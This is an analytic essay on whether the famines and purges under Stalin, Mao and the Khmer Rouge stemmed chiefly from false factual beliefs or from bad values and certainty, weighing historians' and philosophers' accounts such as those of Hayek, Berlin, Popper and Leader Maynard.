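# Mistaken Beliefs or Bad Values: What Caused the Mass Deaths of Utopian Regimes

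## The question and the events behind it

Several twentieth-century governments that promised to build a perfect society presided over famines and mass executions. The worst cases are the Soviet Union under Joseph Stalin, China under Mao Zedong and Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge. At least 25 million people, and perhaps more than twice that number, died there in four episodes between 1931 and 1979. Historians broadly agree on what happened but disagree about how many of the deaths to attribute to the leaders' mistakes and how many to their choices. The leaders held false beliefs about crops, economies and enemies, and some of the deaths followed from those mistakes. But they also decided how many deaths their goals were worth, a question that agricultural science can't answer.

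### A decision in December 1932

By December 1932 famine had reached the Ukrainian countryside, and the Soviet state was still taking grain from farms there through compulsory deliveries, known as procurement. Ukraine had fallen far behind its target, although Moscow had lowered it twice since August. So the Politburo, the small committee at the top of the Communist Party, sent Lazar Kaganovich, one of Stalin's closest deputies, to get the rest.

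Davies and Wheatcroft (2004), in *The Years of Hunger*, follow the trip through Kaganovich's own diary and speeches. He reached Kharkov at ten in the evening on 20 December and immediately called a meeting that lasted until four in the morning. When an official forecast that one region would meet 85 per cent of its plan by New Year, Kaganovich interrupted to say he needed 100. He told district secretaries to organise searches so that peasants would reveal the pits where they had buried grain. Above all, he pressed for the seed that collective farms had set aside for the spring, arguing that the farms could gather seed again after the collection. But a few months later Moscow had to lend Ukraine large amounts of seed.

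Stalin had heard about the starvation. Around the end of the year, Roman Terekhov, the party secretary of the Kharkov region, apparently told him of large-scale famine in Ukraine. Stalin reportedly replied that Terekhov had made up a fable and should join the writers' union, where fools would read his stories. The exchange comes from a 1964 press report, and *The Years of Hunger* leaves open whether that report was based on archives, memoirs or hearsay. Terekhov lost his post in January.

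Did Stalin and Kaganovich think the villages had more grain, or did they accept that the villagers would die? Some evidence supports the first reading. *Famine in Ukraine*, a collection of Soviet documents in translation, includes police testimony that Stalin circulated to the party in early December. The chairman of one farm told his interrogators that the farm had met only 60 per cent of its quota under certain local officials, but that after their dismissal it met the whole quota in two and a half days, with about eight tonnes to spare. Stalin's covering letter called the case typical of a good many districts. Testimony to the secret police is poor evidence of how much grain there was, but it is better evidence of Stalin's thinking, since a man who believed it would expect searches and sackings to produce more grain.

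Other decisions from the same weeks are harder to read that way. On 6 December the Ukrainian authorities blacklisted six villages for sabotage. Their decree, which the Library of Congress has published as *On Blacklisting Villages That Maliciously Sabotage the Collection of Grain*, stopped all deliveries of goods to those villages, emptied their shops and banned their farmers from trading. These penalties would hurt a village with no hidden grain at least as much as one with plenty. In mid-January another senior leader, Valerian Kuibyshev, telegraphed the Lower Volga region to meet its grain export plan unconditionally. On 12 January the Politburo lowered Ukraine's target a third time, so at least some leaders knew by then that the old figure was out of reach. But the Ukrainian leadership forbade its regions to tell the districts, and local collectors kept working to the old figure.

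### Belief, value and certainty

A factual belief is a belief about how the world is, such as what a field will yield or who is a spy, and evidence could show it to be false. A value is what a person wants or will accept, including how many deaths a goal is worth and whose deaths count.

Mistaken beliefs and bad values are easy to distinguish in theory but tend to occur together. In February 1933, during the famine, Stalin quoted Lenin's line that he who does not work shall not eat, and applied it to people who idled and expected others to feed them. *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932–33 Revisited* (Ellman 2007) cites an official report from March 1933, according to which rural organisations were applying the slogan literally: "let them perish". Applying it to starving farmers assumed that they were idlers, a factual belief that any doctor could have refuted. It also assumed that idlers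 may be left to starve, which is a value judgment that medical evidence could not refute.

Certainty is a separate fault. It means holding a belief, whatever its content, so firmly that contrary evidence does not change it. *The Education of a True Believer* (Kopelev, 1980) describes it from the inside. Lev Kopelev, later a dissident, was a young communist who worked on a travelling newspaper during the grain campaign in Ukraine and saw the famine for himself. He blamed it on bunglers and wreckers, as the newspapers did, and when Moscow sacked Terekhov he took this as a sign that the party was dealing with the guilty. "We believed, despite what we ourselves had seen," he wrote decades later. He already had the evidence that a merely ignorant person lacks.

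One way to separate the effects of mistaken beliefs from those of bad values is to ask what a leader would have done with true beliefs and unchanged values, or with better values and unchanged beliefs. This is called the correction test here. For Kaganovich in Kharkov, the first question is whether he would still have emptied the seed barns if he had had an accurate count of the grain left in Ukraine. The second is whether he would have done so if he had still believed in the buried grain but had been unwilling to risk a village's survival for a delivery plan. His error was decisive if the accurate count alone would have stopped him, but not if he would have gone on regardless. It is also possible that either change would have been enough, or that neither would. Nobody can run the experiment, so the answer has to come from what leaders did when good information reached them.

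There are three competing accounts of what caused the deaths. The belief account attributes them mainly to false factual beliefs, the value account to values and certainty, and the institutional account to concentrated power, which blocked truthful reports and left errors uncorrected.

### Collectivisation, procurement and the "kulak"

Collectivisation abolished the family farm and organised peasants into large collective farms. In *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*, Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024) explain how it helped the state procure grain. Stalin's government wanted to industrialise fast, and agriculture, at about 40 per cent of Soviet output in 1928, had to pay for it. The state used procured grain to feed the towns, stock its reserves and pay for imported machinery through exports. Planners based production targets on past output, geography and the supply of rural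 labour, and they intended procurement to leave rural people enough food to work. Forced collectivisation began in late 1929. By the summer of 1932, more than 60 per cent of rural households in the Soviet Union, and almost 70 per cent of those in Ukraine, lived on collective farms.

The procurement system could cause hunger even if no one intended harm. The 1931 harvest was low, but the government did not lower procurement to match. Villages left with too little food ate their seed grain. They then had less to plant, so the next harvest was smaller too, and the state took a share of that as well.

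"Kulak" was the party's word for a rich peasant who exploited his neighbours. Some peasants were richer than others, but according to *The Years of Hunger* the kulaks had never been an easily recognisable group, and by the end of 1932 a million or more families of the richer or less obedient peasants had fled their villages or been expelled. In a resolution of 14 December 1932, the Politburo still claimed that kulaks and other counter-revolutionaries had wormed their way into the collective farms as chairmen, bookkeepers and storekeepers. Anyone who called a man a kulak was therefore making a factual claim, that he was sabotaging the harvest, and also judging how much he mattered. According to Ellman (2005), *The Role of Leadership Perceptions and of Intent in the Soviet Famine*, the state deported 1.8 million people as kulaks between January 1930 and September 1931, before the worst of the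 famine.

### The four events

The Soviet famine of 1931–33 hit the grain-growing regions of Ukraine, the North Caucasus and the Volga, as well as Kazakhstan. Ellman reports an estimate by Davies and Wheatcroft of 5.7 million deaths. Markevich and colleagues put the total at about seven million, with about 40 per cent of the deaths in Ukraine and 1 to 1.5 million in Kazakhstan. Other estimates exceed eight million.

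In 1937 and 1938 Stalin's secret police shot people across the Soviet Union as spies, wreckers and "anti-Soviet elements". Police records list about 680,000 executions in those two years, and estimates that include deaths in custody and in the camps reach about 1.2 million. The dead included much of the Red Army's high command, four years before Germany invaded.

In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to catch up with Britain within fifteen years. It merged China's collective farms into enormous communes and moved workers from farming into industry. The famine that followed was worst from 1959 to 1961 and mainly affected the countryside. In *Great Leap into Famine*, a review of the historian Frank Dikötter's book on the famine, Ó Gráda (2011) reports that specialist demographers estimate between 18 and 32.5 million deaths. Dikötter argues for at least 45 million.

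The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement under Pol Pot, took Cambodia's capital in April 1975 and ruled until a Vietnamese invasion drove it out in January 1979. It emptied the cities, abolished money and made almost everyone work on collective farms. Most estimates of the deaths from starvation, disease, overwork and execution range from 1.5 million to slightly over 2 million, out of a population of about eight million.

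The famine figures vary largely because of how they are calculated. Demographers count excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal conditions, so their totals depend on the normal death rate they assume. China had roughly 650 million people, so raising that rate by one per thousand removes about two million famine deaths over three years. Dikötter assumes a normal rate of 10 per thousand. Ó Gráda finds this implausible, because the rate just after the revolution of 1949 was probably about 25, and a fall from that to 10 would mean the Communists had saved more than thirty million lives before the famine began. He also objects that Dikötter reached 45 million by adding to the highest of the demographers' figures on the basis of discrepancies between party archives and local gazetteers. The demographers' range is safer to use, though it is still very wide.

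### Why "utopian"

"Utopian" fits these regimes because their leaders expected a vastly better society soon and treated present suffering as necessary to reach it. The Soviet leaders' expectations are well documented. Davies and Wheatcroft (2006), in *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932-33*, show that from 1929 the leadership assumed machinery would replace horses within a few years, and that farming would prosper enough to make the peasants' household plots unnecessary. They also think Stalin believed, perhaps as late as the spring of 1932, that his policies would quickly raise living standards for both peasants and workers. Kopelev, further down the ranks, remembered the party promising all mankind an earthly paradise. Ó Gráda attributes China's Great Leap Forward to "utopian euphoria" and revolutionary impatience. The Khmer Rouge meant to reach full communism faster than either the Soviet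 Union or China had.

Stalin explicitly stated the second half, that suffering was necessary to reach the goal, in a May 1935 speech that Ellman quotes at length. He said the country had needed to make sacrifices and economise even on food to create a first-class industry, and that there had been no other way. He was speaking two years after the famine, so this may be an excuse as much as a record of what he thought during the famine.

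Leader Maynard (2022) disputes the view that utopian hopes explain the killing. In *Ideology and Mass Killing*, he argues that mass killings grow out of the ordinary politics of war, policing and national security, pushed to an extreme until civilians look like dangerous criminals. One of his main cases is the Allied bombing of German and Japanese cities, which was not a utopian project. His subject is violence that deliberately targets civilians, so the objection applies more to the executions of 1937–38 than to the famines. If he is right, "utopian" accurately describes what these leaders hoped for but does not explain why they killed. It is best to use the word only as a description until the evidence has been weighed. His definition of ideology combines "interpretive and evaluative ideas", which is close to the distinction between factual beliefs and values.

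All of this assumes that the leaders meant what they said, which still has to be checked against the Soviet, Chinese and Cambodian records separately. If Stalin cared only about power and promised an earthly paradise just to recruit followers, we can learn much more from his case about tyrants than about idealists.

The difference matters today because some people propose cognitive enhancement (raising human intelligence by biological or technical means) so that humanity can handle advanced AI. The people who took on the task of handling it would probably be idealists, with large hopes for the future and strong views on what it was worth. Whether greater intelligence would make them safer depends on what went wrong with the idealists of the last century. If Kaganovich was honestly mistaken about the buried grain, he might have stopped if he had reasoned better. But if he knew the barns were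 empty and thought the factories worth the deaths, greater intelligence would have made him more dangerous.

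## The case that false beliefs were the main cause

On the belief account, Kaganovich's error about the buried grain is typical of the whole record. On this view, the leaders wanted things that many decent people want, such as an end to poverty and safety from invasion, and millions of people died because the leaders were wrong about how to get them. No single author has defended the whole account. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued for the economic part, and the philosopher Allen Buchanan has explained how false beliefs lead well-meaning people into serious wrongs. Leader Maynard has done the most to explain how regimes come to see harmless people as enemies, although he reaches a different conclusion.

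### Errors about economies

In 1978, Hayek proposed a formal debate between leading socialists and leading defenders of the market on the question "Was Socialism a Mistake?" It never took place, so he made his case in *The Fatal Conceit* (1988). He argues that the two sides disagree about facts. He grants that good intentions inspired socialism and that some of the most intelligent people of the age led it. He also concedes that if socialists were right about how economies work, there might be a duty to abolish private ownership of the means of production and let a central authority direct resources. But he thinks they are wrong, and that acting on their error would be deadly: "To follow socialist morality would destroy much of present humankind."

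The error concerns knowledge. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) starts with an imaginary planner who has complete knowledge of what resources exist, what people want and how to turn one into the other. This planner's problem is purely one of logic, and economists can state the solution. The rate at which one good can replace another must be the same in every use. Suppose a tonne of steel can replace two tonnes of timber in bridges but only one in barns. Moving a tonne of steel from barns to bridges then frees two tonnes of timber. The barns need only one of them to replace the steel, so a tonne of timber is left over. The planner keeps making such changes until there are no more gains.

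No real planner can do this, because nobody has all the facts. Much of what matters in production is what Hayek calls "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle, which ship is sailing half empty, and which warehouse has enough spare stock to cover an interruption in supply. People on the spot know these things, and the facts change from day to day.

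They could report to the capital, but a central authority can handle that many facts only by turning them into statistics. Statisticians produce totals by combining things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may determine what should be done. In a provincial grain total, for instance, a tonne of sound seed in one village is the same as a tonne of damp rye in another. Hayek also points out in his later book that local managers would need to know the constantly changing importance of their own resources compared with everyone else's, and would have to report all this in time for the centre to send back instructions.

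So the person on the spot has to make the decision, knowing the local facts but not what is happening elsewhere. Prices supply the missing information. If a source of tin fails, tin becomes more expensive, and thousands of firms use less of it or switch to substitutes, though hardly any of them need to know why the price rose. A government that abolishes markets loses this signal and, according to Hayek, has no known way to replace it.

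By 1945 Hayek thought that people on both sides of politics were coming to accept the need for prices. Leon Trotsky, a leader of the Bolshevik revolution, had written that "economic accounting is unthinkable without market relations". The socialist economist Oscar Lange had promised Ludwig von Mises, who had made the argument 25 years earlier, a statue in the future Central Planning Board. Hayek concluded that the remaining disagreement was purely intellectual. Trotsky's view supports the belief account because he clearly did not hold capitalist values.

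This argument explains waste and shortages better than it explains famine. It explains why a plan drawn up in Moscow would misjudge the harvest on the Lower Volga, but not why officials took seed from people who were starving in front of them. The people on the spot knew the facts, but their orders overrode what they knew. The Soviet Union also kept central planning almost until its collapse in 1991, yet its last major famine ended in 1947. Hayek's answer was that Russia would still have been starving in the 1980s if the market economies had not kept its people alive. That may be true, but it means that a government with bad economics can still buy food abroad, whereas in January 1933 Kuibyshev was demanding grain for export.

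If Hayek is right that nobody can collect all the figures, better figures for particular barns would not have rescued the plan. The planners needed to give up the more general belief that a central authority can run an economy. A cleverer planner who still held that belief would go on planning. Hayek thought clever people were especially prone to it because they overvalue intelligence, assuming that civilisation owes its advantages to deliberate design and that better design will remove its remaining faults.

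He adds that intellectuals are often reluctant to listen to the relevant economics and biology. This reluctance is a form of certainty, which more information does not remove. He also traces the appeal of socialism to instincts of solidarity and altruism that suited small bands of people who all knew one another. If he is right, people held these values first, and the values made the false belief attractive.

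### Errors that a society supplies

Hayek mostly criticised intellectuals and planners, but the famines and purges also depended on large numbers of ordinary people carrying out orders or looking away. Buchanan's work applies to them. He studies how a society's institutions spread the beliefs that moral judgements depend on, a field he calls social moral epistemology. Buchanan (2009), in *Philosophy and Public Policy*, criticises the usual practice of ethics for neglecting how false factual beliefs subvert morality. Someone can start from a decent principle, reason correctly and still do something terrible if everyone around them has the facts wrong. The philosopher John Harris uses a similar diagnosis to defend cognitive enhancement.

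Leader Maynard's article *Rethinking the Role of Ideology in Mass Atrocities* quotes a Nazi doctor who reasoned from a principle that any medical school might teach. He said he wanted to preserve life, and that out of respect for it he would remove a gangrenous appendix from a diseased body. He then said that the Jew was the appendix in the body of mankind.

The same article explains why such claims persuade people who are no more gullible than most. Almost everyone gets most of their knowledge from others, including politicians, scientists, newspapers and community elders, because nobody can check more than a tiny part of it themselves. A Moscow clerk who read in 1932 that kulaks were hiding grain relied on the newspaper much as people rely on an atlas.

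Buchanan (2021) goes further in a later article, *When Knowing What Is Just and Being Committed to Achieving It Is Not Enough*. He argues that false beliefs can help to perpetuate injustice even among people who understand the correct principles of justice, are strongly committed to them and have the political influence to act. They may be too optimistic about how much progress their society has already made, or too pessimistic about how much more it can make. His examples include Americans who think that racism is no longer a serious problem, and people who think that poverty is inevitable because humans are selfish. An ideology can also protect such beliefs from criticism, which he calls acting as a "doxastic" (belief-related) "immune system". A Soviet equivalent of his optimists would be an official who was sure that the collective farms had ended exploitation, and so looked for saboteurs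 when the grain ran out.

The philosopher Rainer Forst doubts that such people understand justice as well as Buchanan supposes. In *Knowing What Justice Means and Being Committed to It* (2021), he argues that knowing what justice means includes being able to recognise injustice. A person who can state the principles but fails to see a blatant violation nearby has only a superficial grasp of them and a weak commitment to them. For example, some people think a society is just once everyone formally has the same rights, and ignore whether everyone can use them. Forst thinks they have misunderstood equality itself, so more facts would not be enough to correct their view. The Nazi doctor's case supports Forst, because describing a people as a diseased organ is much more than a medical error.

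Forst makes a related objection about pessimism, using Hayek as his example. He says that people who agree with Hayek that pursuing social justice leads to serfdom think libertarian principles are right, not that equality is a fine ideal that human nature has put out of reach. Forst argues that beliefs about human nature are part of a conception of justice. If so, Hayek disagreed with the socialists about values as well as facts. Hayek's text gives this some support, because he says he shares some socialist values but doubts that "social justice" means anything.

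Buchanan can reply that a lot depends on how much the person can see. Forst is describing an injustice "clearly visible to the nondeluded", and many injustices are harder to see. A judge who convicts an innocent man on forged evidence may understand justice perfectly well, and what he does when someone exposes the forgery shows how committed he is to it. The same defence is open to the Moscow clerk, who had never seen a starving village, but not to Kopelev, who had seen the famine and still blamed wreckers. Kopelev later became a dissident, so his concern for others may have been sound all along, but it took much more than seeing the villages to make him act on it.

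This reply defends Buchanan's argument as it applies to people at a distance from the victims, but over time the reply may fail even for them. Forst warns that once people consider an injustice unavoidable, they stop caring about it and may eventually stop calling it an injustice. People who believe a factual error for long enough could therefore lose the value that would have made correcting it worthwhile.

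Killing is also a larger step than tolerating an unjust society, and ordinary motives can be enough to make people kill. Morrow (2020), in *The Meaning of Mass Atrocities Beyond Our Moral Fate*, examines an earlier book by Buchanan on moral progress and argues that philosophers who draw lessons from atrocities should pay more attention to social science. Perpetrators have diverse motives, and social and legal norms, as well as moral ones, guide them. A guard who shoots because his unit expects him to may have no false beliefs about the prisoner.

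### Errors about danger

Leader Maynard starts from five decades of research on people who carry out mass killings, which finds that very few are mentally ill and only a small minority kill because they would otherwise be killed. Most must therefore have found the violence acceptable in some way. An older tradition, which he associates with Karl Popper, Isaiah Berlin and Hannah Arendt, attributes this acceptance to revolutionary goals that overturn ordinary morality. Leader Maynard instead attributes it to ordinary ideas about war and policing, which hardline regimes extend to civilians.

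One way they do so is by describing the victims as a threat. *Rethinking the Role of Ideology in Mass Atrocities* gives the example of the Stalinist label "socially harmful elements", which classed people as dangerous before anyone had looked at what they had done. Regimes also declare whole groups guilty, using rumour, repeated anecdotes and official assertion in place of proof. A former member of a Nazi police battalion said he had believed the propaganda that all Jews were criminals, so it had never occurred to him to evade the order to kill them. Leaders also claim that they have no alternative. Communist ideologies often presented the destruction of whole groups as an unavoidable result of historical development.

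All these claims are at least partly about facts, and the strongest evidence that leaders believed them is how often the killing damaged the killers' own cause. When Guatemala's military regime massacred Maya communities to defeat a guerrilla movement, many Maya joined the guerrillas. Even a government that placed no value on Maya lives would have wanted to avoid this. Stalin's purge of the Red Army is a similar case. Bad values can explain why a leader is willing to kill people who stand in his way, but not why he kills people whose deaths weaken him, which probably requires a mistaken belief.

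But a false belief about danger is rarely enough to produce mass killing. In 1915 Ottoman leaders feared that Armenian nationalists would side with Russia in the First World War. Leader Maynard notes that the vast majority of Armenians did not, and that the government had milder ways to protect itself against those who might. Other European empires had similar worries about their minorities but did not try to annihilate them. The Ottoman leaders must also have believed that nothing milder would work, or cared very little how many Armenians died.

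Leader Maynard's article also describes "future-bias", the error of weighing certain deaths now against enormous benefits later without allowing for the chance that the benefits never arrive. Suppose a policy will certainly kill *N* people and has a probability *p* of producing a benefit worth *B* lives. Even someone willing to trade lives should compare *N* with *p* × *B*, but a person with future-bias compares *N* with *B*. Correcting this mistake would not always stop the policy. A planner who values communism at 100 million lives, and who lowers the estimated chance of success from certainty to one in ten, still expects a benefit worth 10 million lives, which is more than most estimates of the deaths in the Soviet famine. How many lives a goal is worth, and whether anyone may make such a trade, are questions of value.

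Leader Maynard's theory supports only part of the belief account. *Rethinking the Role of Ideology in Mass Atrocities* describes six ways of justifying violence. Four rely on threat, guilt, necessity and future-bias, but the other two, treating the victims as less than human and praising the killers for their toughness, owe much more to values. Bolshevik activists were told, "Throw your bourgeois humanitarianism out of the window", an instruction that no fact about harvests could refute. Leader Maynard's doctoral thesis, *Ideologies and Mass Violence* (2014), applies all six justifications to Stalinist repression, Nazi atrocities and Allied bombing.

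Leader Maynard also argues that an ideology can influence how people act even if they do not believe in it, because once hardline ideas are part of a society's norms and institutions, non-believers come under pressure to act as if they believed. An official who knew that a supposed kulak was a poor farmer might still put him on the deportation list. Correcting false beliefs would not change what that official did, since he already knew the truth.

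Sometimes the wrongdoing produces the false belief that is supposed to explain it. *Rethinking the Role of Ideology in Mass Atrocities* points out that people tend to adopt political beliefs that serve their interests or protect their self-esteem. A collector who had just taken a village's last grain had a strong motive to believe that the villagers had hidden more.

### What the belief account predicts

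If false beliefs were the main cause, leaders should have changed course quickly once they accepted the truth, and by enough to stop the deaths, since a leader who never wanted anyone to starve has no reason to wait. But a leader can receive a report without believing it. Stalin may have meant it when he accused Terekhov of making up a fable. If defenders of the belief account explain every ignored warning this way, however, no evidence could count against them. They need an independent sign of what the leader believed, such as a private letter or a decision that makes sense only if he accepted the report. The January 1933 cut in Ukraine's grain target is such a decision.

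If false beliefs were the main cause, we should find that people who shared the leaders' values but had better information also opposed the policy. Many of the critics should be loyal communists who worked close to the fields and argued that the policy would defeat the party's own goals, for example because farms without seed could not deliver grain the following year. Critics who said that no industrial plan could justify starving a village disagreed with the leaders about values, so their opposition better fits the view that bad values were the main cause.

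Terekhov seems to fit the prediction because he reported the famine to Stalin, but Kopelev does not, since he saw the famine and kept collecting grain. Fear makes other cases harder to classify. An official who knew that the barns were empty and said nothing may have agreed with the policy, or he may have seen Terekhov lose his job and feared the same would happen to him.

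## The case that values and certainty were the main cause

In another memoir, *To Be Preserved Forever* (1977), Kopelev explained why he had gone on collecting grain. His generation had believed that the end justified the means, and that it was permissible to destroy even millions of people who stood in the way of communism's triumph. An accurate harvest figure would not have changed that belief. According to the value account, the leaders shared it and had far more power to act on it. On this account, either they would have knowingly accepted an enormous number of deaths, or they were so certain of their doctrine that no evidence of the deaths could make them reconsider.

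### No price too high

The best-known version of the argument comes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who as a child saw the revolution of 1917 in Petrograd. Berlin (1988), in *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, reconstructs the reasoning of someone who believes that human history can reach a perfect final stage. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A society is possible in which people are just, happy and creative, and live in harmony for ever.
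2. The revolutionaries know how to get there.
3. They cannot get there without coercing people, and perhaps killing them.
4. Permanent happiness for all future generations is worth more than any number of lives today.
5. So no price is too high, and nobody who prefers another road may be free to take it.

Berlin attributed this faith to Lenin, Trotsky and Mao and, for all he knew, to Pol Pot.

The problem with the argument is that it can justify any number of deaths. A government that thinks a canal is worth a thousand lives has a reason to abandon it if it expects to lose two thousand. Someone who thinks the goal is worth an unlimited number of lives would have no such reason at any death toll, even if the chance of reaching the goal were tiny.

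Berlin rejected the idea of a perfect society. He thought it rested on an old assumption that every real question has one true answer and that all the true answers fit together. He thought they do not, because complete liberty for the strong destroys equality and strict justice leaves no room for mercy, so any society has to give up some of one good to get more of another. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Berlin offered this as a universal truth about human beings, not as a form of scepticism. He also borrowed a point from the nineteenth-century Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who said that an infinitely remote goal is no goal at all. People certainly die for such a goal, but nobody ever sees it achieved.

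Late in life Berlin wrote a short credo, which the Jack Miller Center has republished. In it he names Lenin, Stalin, Hitler, Mao and Pol Pot and insists that their crimes were not natural disasters. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *Quote For The Day* (2014), he takes up the old excuse that you can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, and writes that the idealists eventually "forget the omelette, and just go on breaking eggs". This is hard to reconcile with the argument above. If the killers have forgotten the goal, its supposed value no longer explains why they kill, and we need some other cause, such as habit or fear.

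Berlin also argued from the logic of the ideas, and he cited no document in which a leader reasons this way. Stalin came fairly close in his speech of May 1935, when he spoke of economising even on food. But his stated goal was a first-class industry, which is a large but limited aim. Someone could defend the famine for the sake of industry without believing in everlasting harmony.

### Goals that argument cannot settle

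Karl Popper reached a similar conclusion through a different argument in his 1947 lecture *Utopia and Violence*. He began with the seemingly harmless idea that an action is rational if it makes good use of the available means to some end. A politician who wants to be rational therefore seems to need a final end, a blueprint of the ideal society, before he acts.

But people can use science only to work out how to reach an end, not to decide which ultimate end to want. Two people with different blueprints may agree on every fact and still have no argument that would settle the matter. Since a country can build only one ideal society, each must convert or crush the other. The violence continues after victory, because the work takes generations and the goal has to stay fixed throughout. If the next generation changed its mind, all the earlier sacrifices would have been for nothing. So the builders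 have to stamp out criticism as well as rivals.

This part of the value account is the hardest to explain by mistaken beliefs, since better information would not reconcile two well-informed utopians who want different things. It also fits the purges better than Berlin's argument does. In 1938 Stalin had Nikolai Bukharin shot, and in 1940 a Soviet agent killed Trotsky in Mexico. Both victims had wanted communism all their lives and disagreed with Stalin about what it required. It fits the Ukrainian peasants less well, because they had no plan of their own for an ideal society, and by the winter of 1932 most of them wanted only to keep enough grain to live on.

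Popper probably overstates how little argument can settle disagreements about ultimate ends. People do sometimes change their minds about them, and citizens of democracies constantly disagree about them without violence. The further demand that everybody work to a single plan makes the disagreement violent. Popper wanted to drop that demand. He thought governments should fight specific evils such as poverty and disease, which people agree on more easily, and never sacrifice one generation for the happiness of a later one.

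### Rights as a bourgeois illusion

Most people who want something badly still think there are things they may not do to get it. The political theorist Steven Lukes asked why communists so often accepted no such limits. In *Marxism and Morality* (1985) and later in *On the Moral Blindness of Communism* (2001), he traced this to what Karl Marx and his followers thought rights were for.

Lukes accepts a common view that people need rights because goods are scarce, sympathy for strangers is limited, people disagree about how to live, and nobody knows enough to be trusted with everyone else's life. Marx thought communism would remove the conditions that set people against each other, so rights would no longer have a purpose. He regarded rights as a product of class society, and in 1843 he described the rights of man as the rights of an egoist cut off from his community. A communist who fully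 accepted this view would interpret an appeal to a peasant's rights as a defence of the peasant's property.

This leaves a period between the revolution and the good society when the old rights have lost their authority but the conditions that would make them unnecessary have not arrived. During that period, the only test of an action is whether it brings communism closer. Trotsky took this position in *Their Morals and Ours* (1938), arguing that a means is justified if it leads to greater human power over nature and to the end of some people's power over others. The order to throw bourgeois humanitarianism out of the window applied the same reasoning to a village.

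Lukes argued that Marxist doctrine gave communists nothing with which to resist crimes committed in its name. A party member could object that shooting hostages was bad tactics, but would find it much harder to say that the hostages had a right to live. Lukes did not think communists lacked moral feelings. Many had joined the party out of anger at how employers and landlords treated the poor, and he admired the Marxist vision of human freedom.

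Someone who knew Marxist doctrine thoroughly could still object, though. Karl Kautsky, the most respected Marxist theorist of his day, condemned the Bolshevik terror in 1919. A belief in rights also doesn't guarantee that officials will prevent mass deaths. British officials, who came from a country proud of its liberties, governed India through famines that killed some 25 to 30 million people. Lukes explains well why so few people inside the party protested on behalf of the victims, but he does not show that the doctrine was enough to start the killing.

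### True believers and fanatics

Berlin and Popper describe people who reason their way from a goal to violence. Katsafanas (2019), in *Fanaticism and Sacred Values*, examines people who are hardly swayed by reasoning about harms. He starts from the view of Locke, Hume and Kant that a fanatic has an unshakeable ideal and refuses to examine it because he thinks it comes from a source beyond reason, such as a revelation. Katsafanas objects that this description fits many harmless people. Pope Francis and a Buddhist sage both appear to meet it. He calls anyone who fits the description a "true believer" and asks what else makes someone a fanatic.

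Katsafanas adds four traits. The fanatic has a sacred value, meaning one that he will not compromise, question or weigh against anything else. He needs to treat it as sacred because his sense of who he is would otherwise fall apart. He feels that the value loses standing when other people reject it. And he identifies with a group whose members share it. Together, these traits make an outsider's disagreement feel like an attack on the value, the group and the fanatic's own identity. That disposes him to treat the outsider as an enemy to get rid of, though circumstances may prevent the violence.

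Katsafanas's main example is Charles Freeman, a farmer and mail carrier in nineteenth-century Massachusetts, who stabbed his small daughter to death because he believed God had asked for a sacrifice. Freeman said she would come back to life by morning, and when she didn't, he said it would happen on the third day. When the third day passed, he was untroubled, because "day" in scripture might mean any length of time. Katsafanas points out that this is a clever answer. Freeman could reason well, and failed only in refusing to doubt one belief.

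Katsafanas does not discuss Stalin or Mao, and we know too little about either man's inner life to say whether his sense of self depended on communism. But Katsafanas's description fits the way communist parties treated disagreement, even among loyal members, as a danger to the cause. Kopelev is a more doubtful case. He explained away the famine much as Freeman explained away the third day, but he later gave up the doctrine and managed to live without it, so he may have been a true believer without ever becoming a fanatic.

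The content of the value also matters. Katsafanas thinks someone who holds freedom from coercion sacred could hardly be a wholehearted fanatic about it, because forcing it on others would violate it. This supports Lukes's case, because if respect for other people's freedom makes fanaticism harder to sustain, then teaching a generation to despise that respect removes a safeguard against fanaticism.

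### Counting the atrocities

In a 2026 essay, David Althaus and co-authors make the broadest claim for the value account and give numbers for it. They define ideological fanaticism by three characteristics: dogmatic certainty, a division of the world into a good "us" and an evil "them", and a readiness to use any means, including mass violence. As an example of dogmatic certainty, they cite the Khmer Rouge slogan that Angkar, "the Organisation", cannot make mistakes. They think the worst cases need all three characteristics, because a "Bayesian Nazi" who adjusted his beliefs to the evidence might still be argued out of them, and someone who hates his enemies but will not use violence does them little harm.

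To find out how much of history's killing fits this description, Althaus and his co-authors collected 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, 266 million in total. The ten worst account for 181 million of the deaths (68 per cent). They judge that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten. The exceptions are King Leopold's rule in the Congo, which they attribute mainly to greed, and the First World War. They also classified by motive the events that killed more than 500,000 people, and attribute 69 per cent of those deaths to fanatical actors.

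These figures depend on many judgement calls, and the essay is open about most of them. "Major cause" means only that fanaticism was among the handful of most important factors, and the Second World War appears as three separate entries. Death tolls are also uncertain. Leader Maynard puts deaths in mass killings since 1900 at between 80 and 200 million. In *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (2021), Eswaran studied the same two centuries statistically and found that all three factors were associated with atrocities, which provides some independent support. But Eswaran treats ideology as a source of group identity that intensifies a struggle for territory. That supports what Althaus and his co-authors say about "us" and "them" more than it supports Berlin's argument about perfect societies.

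The table covers intentional killing and leaves out famines its compilers consider accidental, because they think intentional deaths reveal what people ultimately want. The law punishes murder more severely than manslaughter partly for the same reason. The compilers include the Ukrainian famine because they believe Stalin deliberately made it worse to destroy the independence movement, though historians dispute this. They leave out the famines in British India and the roughly 30 million deaths of the Great Leap Forward, which they attribute to "delusional agricultural theories". They do count deaths from hunger and disease in three poorly recorded nineteenth-century events, including the Taiping Rebellion in China, because nobody can separate those deaths from the violence.

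One reader objected that this is circular, because if you count only deliberate killings, you will find fanatics behind them. Althaus replied that people also kill deliberately for land, profit or personal glory, so the result could have been different, as the two exceptions in the table show. He added that including famines would not change the result much, and that anyone who includes them should explain why they leave out epidemics, cancer and old age.

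The reply answers the charge of circularity, but it does much less to show that values mattered more than mistaken beliefs, because the restriction removes the deaths that error is most likely to explain. The table leaves out the Great Leap famine, the deadliest of the four episodes in the Soviet Union, China and Cambodia. The comparison with cancer doesn't help, because cancer deaths, unlike the famine deaths, aren't caused by a government confiscating food. Althaus also said in the same exchange that ideological zealotry clearly drove the Great Leap. That is compatible with calling the deaths unintended only if they resulted from certainty about a false theory and not from a willingness to see people die.

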